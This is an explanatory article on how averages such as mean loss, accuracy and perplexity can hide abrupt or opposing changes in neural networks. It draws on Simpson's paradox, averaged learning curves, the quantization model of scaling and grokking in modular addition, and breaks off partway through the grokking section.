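# How summary statistics can mislead in studies of neural network behaviour, and what aggregate metrics hide

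## What a summary statistic keeps and what it discards

A summary statistic, or aggregate metric, is one number computed from many measurements, most commonly an average. Neural network researchers depend on these numbers at almost every stage, because nobody could work through millions of separate errors. They watch average error fall during training, rank finished models by average test scores, and forecast a larger model's performance from the averages of smaller ones. But an average discards most of the detail in the measurements, and a network can change a great deal, internally or in its behaviour on particular inputs, while its average stays flat or follows a smooth trend.

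A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the correct ones. A language model is trained on text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), to predict each token from those before it. The loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's confidence in them.

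A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Plotting mean loss across checkpoints gives a training curve. Plotting mean loss across many models that differ in size, or in the amount of data or computing power used to train them, often gives a regular curve too, and a formula fitted to that curve, usually a power law, is a scaling law. None of these curves shows how a network arrives at its outputs. To find that out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a mechanism (or circuit), the set of internal components that together compute a particular behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, if possible one as explicit as pseudocode.

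### The arithmetic of a mean

Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_N for the losses on N examples. The mean loss is

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N.

Fixing the mean loss L gives one equation in N unknowns. Any N − 1 non-negative losses that sum to at most N × L will satisfy it once the last loss makes up the difference, so infinitely many sets of per-example losses share the same mean. With four examples and a mean of 2, one network might have losses of 2, 2, 2, 2, another 0, 0, 4, 4, and a third 1, 1, 1, 5. The first network is equally mediocre on every example, while the second has zero loss on half of them and does badly on the rest.

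The values in an average can also be averages themselves. The loss on one document is usually a mean over its tokens, so a researcher who looks at documents one by one is still looking at summaries. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss on each datapoint from the aggregated loss over a dataset. Because one example may benefit from several things that the network learned at different times, its method also splits each example's loss change along directions in the space of weights.

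Datasets can agree on several summary statistics and still have very different shapes. In the standard example, from 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four sets of eleven (x, y) points. In every set, x has mean 9 and variance 11, y has mean 7.5 and variance of about 4.12, the correlation is about 0.816, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The typical distance of the points from that line also agrees to within about a thousandth, according to figures in *An EDA/Graphics Example*, from the US standards institute NIST. But when plotted, one set scatters around a straight line, another follows a smooth curve, and a third is a straight line with a single outlier. In the fourth, ten points share the value x = 8 and one is at x = 19; without that one point, no slope could be estimated.

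Anscombe was writing against a belief he thought his colleagues had absorbed in their training, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough", as Scientific American quotes him. His own numbers are exact, and y = 3 + 0.5x is the best straight line through the curved data. The error is in assuming that a straight line is the right thing to fit, and calculating the slope more precisely would not reveal it. Similarly, mean loss is a correct average, but a reader can wrongly assume that the loss on each example, or the network's internals, changes in the same way.

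### Five ways a number misleads

*Staggered changes* are abrupt changes that happen at different times and produce a smooth average. Suppose the examples fall into ten equal groups, and at each training step one more group's loss drops from 3 to 1. The mean loss falls by 0.2 at every step, even though each group improves all at once.

*Cancellation* happens when changes of opposite sign leave an average nearly unchanged. If half of the examples go from a loss of 2 to 1 and the other half from 2 to 3, the mean stays at 2 even though every example has changed. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which may be a partial example, tests whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The analysis found no spillover when it pooled all contexts, but splitting the results by context revealed significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical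 appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Improvements elsewhere could have offset the damage, or many unaffected questions could have diluted it, and a pooled null result cannot distinguish the two.

*Unequal weighting* arises when a few extreme examples, or a large number of common ones, dominate the average. Nine tokens with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 10 have a mean loss of 1.09, and the one high-loss token accounts for 92% of it. If a test has 950 questions in English and 50 in Welsh, a drop in Welsh accuracy from 80% to 20% lowers the overall score by only three points. Extreme values often dominate perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss per token (lower is better). *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) examined the perplexity of individual tokens in program code and found that a few very high values dominated it.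 Variable names, function calls and literals all produced these spikes. Some spikes may mark code that is hard to follow, but others may only mark rare words, so their average is hard to interpret.

Two networks can get the same score through different mechanisms. For example, a network that adds by a general procedure and one that has memorised the table of two-digit sums both score 100% on two-digit problems. The same score can also hide differences in behaviour. *SyntaxBench* (2026) asked Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, whether strings of letters were palindromes. The model was right on 43.0% of palindromes and 96.5% of other strings, so it leaned strongly towards answering "no". Its overall accuracy was 69.75%, about the same as that of a model that gets each kind of string right 70% of the time. Splitting the results by correct answer is enough to reveal this difference in behaviour,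 but a difference in internals can remain hidden after every such split. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) offers a partial check. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in only a few tokens and measures how much of the perplexity difference between them arises at those tokens, since a model may prefer the correct sentence for reasons that have little to do with the words that make it correct.

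*Distortion by the metric's own formula* can occur even when every example counts equally and nothing cancels out. Suppose two models each predict ten tokens. The first gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.001 once, so it is right nine times. The second gives the correct token 0.6 seven times and 0.4 three times. It is wrong those three times because it gives another token 0.5. Yet the second model has the better (lower) perplexity, 1.88 against 2.19, because the logarithm makes the penalty for one confident mistake very large.

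In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem formally. By comparing combinations of confidence and accuracy that yield equal perplexity, they find that a more confident model achieves lower perplexity only if its accuracy has also risen enough. They also prove that if a model from a broad class of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The proof does not show how often a user would encounter such sequences.

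These five overlap. In the ten-token example, the formula misleads because one token contributes almost nine tenths of the first model's total loss, which is also a form of unequal weighting. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Looking at examples separately reveals staggered changes and cancellation, but it does not show whether a network computes its answers or has memorised them.

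### Simpson's paradox

Unequal weighting has one consequence strange enough to have its own name. Suppose two models have each answered 1,000 questions, with the following results.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Model B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

Model A is better on easy questions, better on hard questions, and thirty points worse overall. Each overall score is a weighted average of the two rates, and the weights differ:

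A: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

B: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

The reversal disappears if both models are given the same mix. On A's mix, B would score 35% against A's 45%, and on B's mix, A would score 85% against B's 75%.

The effect is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described it around 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), it can happen only if the grouping (here, difficulty) is related both to success and to which model answered. A full reversal is impossible if both models have the same mix of groups, or if one model's lowest success rate in any group exceeds the other's highest. Simulations cited in the entry put the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table at no more than about 3%, but real data are not randomly generated.

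The condition about equal mixes holds for ordinary benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions, but it can fail in records of use, where people choose which system gets which job. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project can accept or reject) submitted by five AI coding agents. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, and the agents did these jobs in different proportions. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% to 77.9%) but a higher one on test-writing tasks (64.7% to 59.6%). This falls well short of a Simpson reversal, because Codex was far ahead on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%). The test-writing gap was also not among the six comparisons that remained significant after the paper's correction for multiple testing. The 16-point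 gap between documentation and features is a stronger reason to split results by task than this one exception.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, reports a fuller reversal in 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents, dated December 2024 to July 2025. Requests that credited a co-author, in most cases a human, merged 53.8% of the time, against 79.8% for the rest. Within four of the five agents, however, co-authored requests merged more often. The rates were 47.4% against 6.2% for GitHub Copilot and 55.1% against 21.6% for Devin, and co-authored requests did slightly better for Cursor and Claude Code. The pooled result was due almost entirely to Codex, which supplied 64.9% of all requests, had a high merge rate, and credited a co-author in only 1.2% of its requests.

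If the analysis had stopped there, it would have replaced one misleading number with several others. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same code repository, Devin's advantage shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, but many of its solo requests were unfinished drafts containing a single commit (one saved batch of changes). Among requests with several commits, Copilot's advantage was 4.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This last estimate is weak because only 38 solo Copilot requests had more than one commit, and the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 22 points. Still, these results show that choosing how to split an average into its parts, or disaggregate it, requires knowing what causes what, which can't be learned from the table of results alone.

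### Which numbers to trust

The metrics discussed so far, such as mean loss and merge rate, have exact definitions. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that the AI company Anthropic posted in March 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn worry about a less settled case. Interpretability researchers often invent a metric to stand for some property, such as how understandable a network's internal features are, and then measure it with great care. Error bars on a plot of that metric show how precisely it was measured, but not whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own work, a training penalty based on the tanh function that looked promising on summary statistics until somebody inspected the features.

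Olah and Jermyn argue that mature sciences can rely on single numbers because their hypothesis spaces are constrained. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against one named rival by measuring a single quantity for which the two theories predict different values. In a young field, the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and a more exact measurement of the Sun's output would not have led them to it. Olah and Jermyn conclude that a single number carries too little information to guide a search through possibilities that nobody has listed yet.

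According to the essay, researchers use summary statistics partly because of their tools. A line plot works in nearly every science and every reader understands it, but it needs one number per point. Richer data need purpose-built and often interactive displays, which take effort to make. The other reason the essay gives is social. Researchers who present results in a common format can defend their work as, at worst, still recognisable science, whereas someone who presents a hundred pictures of features has to justify the method as well as the finding.

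This is an argument from analogy and experience. The essay gives no count of how often metrics have misled researchers, and its case is much stronger for newly invented metrics than for accuracy on a fixed test. The argument also doesn't settle what should replace the numbers. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for structure so intricate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it, like the cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope. But they concede that people also fool themselves very easily with qualitative work. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, can look richly structured when most of that structure comes from the image itself. Olah and Jermyn's own examples of informative structure also include a pattern in summary statistics, the straight line that scaling laws make on a logarithmic plot.

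In some theories of learning, a handful of statistics is provably enough to predict a network's performance. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) review this work for neuroscientists in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*. They require the statistics to be few compared with the number of neurons and sufficient to predict performance throughout learning. In theoretical work, the second requirement means that the statistics obey a closed set of equations, so no further information from the full network is needed.

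Their simplest example is a perceptron, which multiplies each of D inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ. A "teacher" perceptron with weights v supplies the correct answers, and a "student" with weights w learns from them. With independent Gaussian inputs, two overlaps determine the student's error on new data:

Q = (w · w) / D  and  R = (w · v) / D.

Q measures the size of the student's weights, and R measures their agreement with the teacher's. These two numbers determine the average error because the student's sum and the teacher's sum, each divided by √D, are jointly Gaussian, with Q as the student's variance, R as the covariance, and a fixed variance for the teacher. If σ leaves its input unchanged and the teacher's variance is 1, the mean squared error is Q − 2R + 1, which reaches zero when the student matches the teacher and Q = R = 1. For large D and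 a suitably scaled learning rate, Q and R also follow a pair of deterministic equations during training, so they predict the whole learning curve even when the network has many thousands of weights.

The reduction extends to networks with one small hidden layer. A network with 1,000 inputs and three hidden units has 3,003 trainable weights, and 21 statistics replace them when it learns from a teacher network of the same shape. Another form of the reduction applies to very wide, deep networks, where the statistics are tables of how similarly each layer responds to each pair of training examples. The theory also requires matching tables for the gradients, the signals that drive the weight changes, and it assumes random initial weights and far fewer training examples than neurons per layer.

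This only partly answers Olah and Jermyn, because the sufficient statistics come from a worked theory of a particular network, task and learning rule, and a young field lacks that knowledge. The loss is also not one of these statistics. In the simple case above, a student with Q = 1 and R = 0.75 and another with Q = 0.5 and R = 0.5 both have an error of 0.5, so a plot of error alone would not distinguish them.

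The statistics are also sufficient only for predicting performance. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that rotating a layer's whole pattern of activity leaves the similarity tables unchanged, so what each neuron responds to can be completely reorganised without affecting behaviour. This makes error easier to forecast, because the neurons' individual roles drop out of the calculation, but someone looking for the mechanism may need to know those roles. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues add that theorists are only beginning to work out which statistics are sufficient for which architectures.

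## Theory: how many abrupt changes can average to a smooth curve

Staggered changes were a problem in psychology long before language models existed. In a typical learning experiment, many people or animals practise the same task, and the group's average score usually rises gradually from round to round. In the 1950s the psychologist William Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot show how any individual learned. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, repeats the warning and applies it to curves from one of its authors' own research. A participant may discover a sorting rule suddenly, but participants discover it at different times, so the average at each round mixes people who have the rule with people who don't.

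Suppose that everyone scores 50% by guessing until they find the rule, and 100% from then on. If F(t) is the share of people who have found it by round t, the group's mean score is

50% + 50% × F(t).

This curve records when people found the rule and contains nothing about how quickly any of them improved.

The review *Slow or sudden* (2022) lists group averaging among the reasons why researchers came to think of animal learning as slow and gradual. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam fitted a curve to each animal separately and reported abrupt, often step-like rises. The psychologist Justin Harris followed their suggestion and fitted individual curves to rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often began responding late, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. Harris also found that each rat's record was fitted equally well by a formula in which the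 strength of the association grows smoothly from the first trial and the rat starts to respond only when that strength crosses a threshold. Even in an individual animal, then, a delayed start in behaviour is compatible with steady growth in the association.

It is still unclear whether some of psychology's most familiar effects develop gradually in individuals. People's immediate memory for a list improves when that list recurs during an experiment, and the improvement looks gradual in almost every study. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026) points out that those studies aggregate over participants, so the gradual curve does not guarantee that any one participant learned gradually.

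Averaging can also change a curve's mathematical form. An exponential decline removes the same proportion in every interval, while a power-law decline removes a smaller proportion as time passes. Take two equally strong memories, one that loses half its strength every day and one that loses 1%. Their average loses about 25% on the first day, 17% on the second and 11% on the third. By the eleventh day it is losing about 1% a day, because almost nothing remains of the faster-fading memory. The average of two exponential declines therefore slows down as a power-law decline does.

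Psychologists argued over whether such averaging had produced the power laws for forgetting and practice. Averaging can't account for all of them, since some individual forgetting curves also fit a power law better than an exponential. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, brought the argument into machine learning, where a learning curve usually plots error on new data against the number of training examples. Some researchers average hundreds or thousands of these curves to get a clean one, and Viering and Loog warn that this can mask features of the individual curves. In their review, they found no formula that fits learning curves in general.

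### From exponentials to a power law

Repeated attempts at test questions are a convenient example because the average can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model tries a question k times and passes if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. Each further attempt multiplies this chance by 1 − p, so it falls exponentially with k. When p = 0.5, the chance that nine attempts all fail is only 0.2%.

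Now suppose that the test has many questions and that their values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

The mean failure rate falls as a power law, from 10% after nine attempts to 1% after ninety-nine, even though the chance of failure on each question falls exponentially.

The average slows down because the easy questions drop out first. Among questions that are still unsolved after k attempts, the mean value of p is 1/(k + 2). The first attempt therefore solves half of the questions, the ninth solves a tenth of those remaining, and the ninety-ninth solves a hundredth. Each question's p stays constant and only the mix of unsolved questions changes, but somebody who saw only the average might conclude that extra attempts become less effective on each question.

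This result depends on the hardest questions. If we remove the hardest tenth of the test, so that the values of p are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, the mean failure rate becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1), which is close to an exponential rather than a power law. After ninety-nine attempts, it is about three in ten million instead of one in a hundred.

A Beta distribution covers many other ways in which difficulty could vary. It has two parameters, r and s, and its density is proportional to p^(r − 1) × (1 − p)^(s − 1), with r = s = 1 giving the even spread. For large k, the mean failure rate is approximately

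[Γ(r + s)/Γ(s)] × k^(−r),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The exponent depends only on r, which controls how many questions have success rates near zero, and s affects only the constant in front. With s = 1, the mean failure rate after 100 attempts is 8.8% for r = 0.5, 1.0% for r = 1 and 0.02% for r = 2.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this reasoning to explain a real scaling curve. Brown and colleagues (2024) had given language models many independent attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. (When success is nearly certain, this quantity is almost equal to the failure rate.) Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed results from Pythia, a family of open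 language models in a range of sizes, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. They found that the same quantity fell exponentially on each problem and followed a power law only in the average.

They also proved more generally that if the density of success rates p near zero behaves like C × p^(r − 1), then for large k the negative log of the average success rate approaches C × Γ(r) × k^(−r). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average requires this kind of density. The Pythia success rates fitted this requirement well. Schaeffer and colleagues described them with a relative of the Beta distribution, rescaled because most of the models' best success rates were far below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1.

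Knowing the distribution also helps with forecasting. The usual method plots the average against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual problems and calculated the average from that. The fit could also use the number of problems with no successes, even though their success rates were too low to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's, and it matched the line fit's accuracy with between a hundred and ten thousand times less computation. On the real data, the two methods largely agreed when they used every available attempt, but nobody knows the true exponent there.

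No finite test can follow a power law indefinitely. After enough attempts, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on the hardest solvable problem and falls exponentially. If 128 problems had success rates rising in equal steps from 1/128 to 1, the mean failure rate after 100 attempts would be 0.65%, compared with 0.99% from the formula 1/(k + 1). It is also unclear why real benchmarks should have the spread of difficulty needed to produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law.

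An exponential looks like an abrupt change on a logarithmic axis, although it isn't one in the ordinary sense. For a problem with a small p, the chance of failure falls from 90% to 10% while the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. This looks like a fairly narrow drop between two flat stretches on a plot that covers many powers of ten. The average then roughly measures how many problems have already had their drop.

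### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that scaling laws come from abrupt changes. They wanted to reconcile the smooth fall of mean loss with abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, although researchers dispute whether those sudden appearances are real. Their model assumes that prediction depends on indivisible skills, called quanta, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network either has a skill or lacks it. The model also assumes that how often each skill is useful for predicting text follows a power law, and that a well-trained network acquires skills in order of usefulness.

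The derivation is short. Rank the skills from most to least used, and suppose that each token depends on exactly one of them. The chance that a random token depends on skill number j is

p_j = j^(−(a + 1)) / ζ(a + 1),

where a is a positive constant and ζ(a + 1) is the sum of j^(−(a + 1)) over all j, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let a token's loss be H if the network lacks the relevant skill and h if it has it. A network with the first n skills has a mean loss of

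L_n = h + (H − h) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The loss h is the floor that remains when the network has every skill, and H − h is the reducible loss at the start. The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing, which is also the share of reducible loss that remains. Replacing that sum by an integral gives

L_n − h ≈ (H − h) × n^(−a) / (a × ζ(a + 1)).

The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^(−a). For a = 1, ζ(2) = π²/6 ≈ 1.645, and the exact sums are as follows.

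| Skills acquired | Reducible loss remaining | Share of the original removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |

When a model learns a skill, the change is sudden and complete for the tokens that depend on it. The mean looks smooth because each of the later skills affects few tokens. The first few steps would be obvious on a plot, but the hundred-and-first would be too small to see.

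To obtain the usual kind of scaling law, Michaud and colleagues had to relate n to a network's size or training. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters (weights), n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−a). If a network must instead see some minimum number of examples of a skill to acquire it, rarer skills need a larger dataset. With D examples, n is then proportional to D^(1/(a + 1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a + 1)). If a = 1, a hundred times as much data yields ten times as many skills and a tenth of the excess loss. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

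Michaud and colleagues relaxed one of these assumptions by letting the loss before learning depend on how rare the skill is, and the result was still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction. The assumption that skills are discrete matters much more, and they say it is probably their riskiest.

### Testing it on parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, a task built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three task bits, and the network must decide whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with a = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears far more often than the rarest.

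Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons, and separately varied the amount of data from ten thousand to five million examples. Mean loss fell as a power law in network size, training steps and data. When they split it by subtask, the loss on each one stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were. Staggered changes can therefore add up to a scaling law in a trained network.

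The theory predicts that loss falls with training steps with an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. The gap is partly because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The rest of the gap may be partly because the list of subtasks ends at 500, which makes the loss fall faster as the network approaches the end of the list.

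The measured exponents for data were well above the prediction when a was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they stopped each run when test loss was lowest, before some subtasks had been learned. When they also counted subtasks learned later, the total grew with data roughly as the theory predicts. For network size, the exponent was below a when a was small and above it when a was large.

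### Testing it on language models

Language is a harder test because nobody designed ordinary text as a list of separate subtasks. Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and recorded the loss on every token. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers. For the six smaller models, mean loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the power law, and they left it out when measuring the exponent.

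If the quantization model is right and the exponent a is 0.083, a network must learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its reducible loss.

The losses on individual tokens did not split into two groups, as they would if each token depended on one skill that a model either had or lacked. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But tokens with near-zero loss contribute little to the mean. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

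Michaud and colleagues then looked at how the loss on a single token changed from one model size to the next. On some tokens the loss dropped at a particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They borrowed terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic, and each new skill improves their prediction a little.

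That reading makes the hypothesis uncomfortably hard to disprove. Enough small steps can reproduce any gradual decline, so a gradual curve is not evidence against discrete skills unless somebody can identify the skills independently. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

The sharp curves are not secure evidence either. Each model size had only one training run, with one random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights). Michaud and colleagues caution that a sudden drop on one token could therefore be noise. With several seeds per size, they could have checked whether the drop was still sudden after averaging that token's loss over the seeds. Among 10 million token curves with seven points each, random variation alone could produce many that look like steps.

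They also tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient, which records how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. If two predictions rely on the same internal components, their gradients should be similar, so the researchers grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the clusters made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numerical sequence. But the method assumes that each token depends on a single skill, which the scaling curves had suggested is false for most tokens.

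The cluster sizes allowed a numerical check. If a = 0.083, the frequencies of skills should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues considered roughly compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But a slope of −1.24 corresponds to a = 0.24, nearly three times the expected value. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take only about 18 times as many skills, instead of 4,200 times as many. The method also failed to recover the known slope on sparse parity, giving about −1.1 instead of −1.4.

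The model's predicted relation between exponents is not much better supported. With a = 0.083, the model predicts that loss falls with training steps at an exponent of about 0.077, but the Pythia training curves gave values between 0.037 and 0.06. Michaud and colleagues also compared size and data exponents from earlier research on many kinds of network, and found them too messy to support or contradict the model.

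### Testing it on board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the model outside language. AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself, and its playing strength follows scaling laws. The frequencies of board positions in its games also follow a power law, because every game starts from the same position and then branches. A few early positions recur constantly, and most later ones are rare.

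The quantization model predicts that a network will learn common positions before rare ones. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that loss was lowest on the most common positions and rose with rarity. Frequency predicted the order of learning better than difficulty did, since the common positions were the harder ones. They come early in the game, so more continuations can follow from them, and a conventional solver took much longer to evaluate them.

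However, the loss did not have the shape the model predicts. If each position were a separate skill, loss would be low up to some rank and then jump to a higher level, but it rose smoothly. Neumann and Gros suggest that board positions are not independent skills, which is plausible, since a network that learns to spot a threat can use that knowledge in many positions. If so, the experiment supports learning in order of frequency but not discreteness. The formula for the scaling exponent also does not carry over directly, because its derivation requires frequencies that fall faster than 1/j, and in these training games they fell at exponents of roughly 0.8 to 1.0.

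Neumann and Gros could alter how often each position occurred, which is impossible with a fixed body of text, by changing how randomly the trained agents chose moves. When the distribution of positions changed, the scaling exponent changed too, even in a range where the quality of the agents' moves stayed the same. The scaling exponent and the exponent of the position distribution moved together, but their relation was not the linear one that the quantization model predicts.

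In two other games, Oware and Checkers, the largest agents played worse than smaller ones. Many games of this kind converge on a small set of endings, which makes some late positions unusually common. The larger agents had lower loss on these late positions and higher loss on early ones, which matter more for winning. Mean loss over all positions could therefore fall while the agent's play got worse.

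### What the shape of an average cannot identify

An average can fall steadily even when some of its components rise. Viering and Loog give an example with coins of unknown bias. A learner that considers every bias equally likely starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, and after one flip gives a probability of 2/3 to whichever side came up. Averaged over all biases, the expected loss on the next flip falls from 0.69 to 0.64. But if the coin is fair, the first prediction was already perfect, and the expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. The average loss still falls because the learner gains more on biased coins than it loses on fair ones.

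Components with different shapes can also have the same average. The curve 1/(k + 1) came from questions on which the chance of failure declines exponentially. It could equally come from questions that a model always fails before a certain attempt and always passes from then on, if half of them switch at the first attempt, a sixth at the second, a twelfth at the third, and so on. Or every question could have a failure rate of 1/(k + 1), in which case the average would describe each question accurately. The plot of the mean would be identical in all three cases, so measuring it more precisely would not help to tell them apart.

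Any curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0 can be an average of either abrupt or gradual changes. Abrupt changes produce it if each component switches from 1 to 0 and the share that have not yet switched equals the height of the curve at each point. Gradual changes produce it if every component follows the curve itself. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence for or against abrupt changes within a network.

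The aggregate curve's shape is informative only when there are independent grounds for an assumption about its components. Schaeffer and colleagues could infer the density of very hard problems from a power law because independent attempts with a fixed chance of success must produce an exponential on each problem, and they checked this problem by problem. Michaud and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for language. They inferred the frequencies of skills from a scaling exponent by assuming that skills are discrete, which is itself in question.

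## Controlled experiments on small networks

Nobody can list all the skills involved in predicting ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model's gradual training curve combines abrupt improvements in separate skills. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem. In multitask sparse parity, for example, Michaud and colleagues knew all the subtasks before training began. In arithmetic, researchers can work out which digits of a sum need a carry without looking at the network's score. If a network does only one small task, they can also sometimes read its whole algorithm from its weights. They can then compare the usual training curve with an independent record of what the network had learned at each point.

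### Grokking in modular addition

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, apparently because it has memorised the answers. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, using the whole training set at every step, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

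They then worked out how the trained network does the sum. It converts numbers to angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 marks, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles and the wrap-around happens automatically. For a whole number k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The input layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b.
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). For the cosine, they use the rule cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v, with u = w_k a and v = w_k b, and for the sine they use the matching rule.
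3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

A single value of k would give some wrong answers scores very close to the maximum. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call its key frequencies.

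To check this account, they used ablation, removing part of a network's computation to see how the output changes. They split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies and deleted selected frequencies. Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. If the network had also relied on some other method, the second deletion should have raised the loss.

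### Progress measures

A progress measure is a metric that tracks how far a mechanism has formed, and it is built from knowledge of that mechanism. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), the term comes from 2022 research by Barak and colleagues on sparse parity problems. Nanda and colleagues turned their two kinds of ablation into progress measures and applied them to checkpoints throughout training.

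*Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only a constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the trigonometric algorithm alone is enough to produce the correct answers.

*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five of them should raise the loss only slightly. A low excluded loss therefore suggests that the network relies on memorised answers, and a high one suggests that it relies on the trigonometric algorithm.

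The two measures divide the run into three phases.

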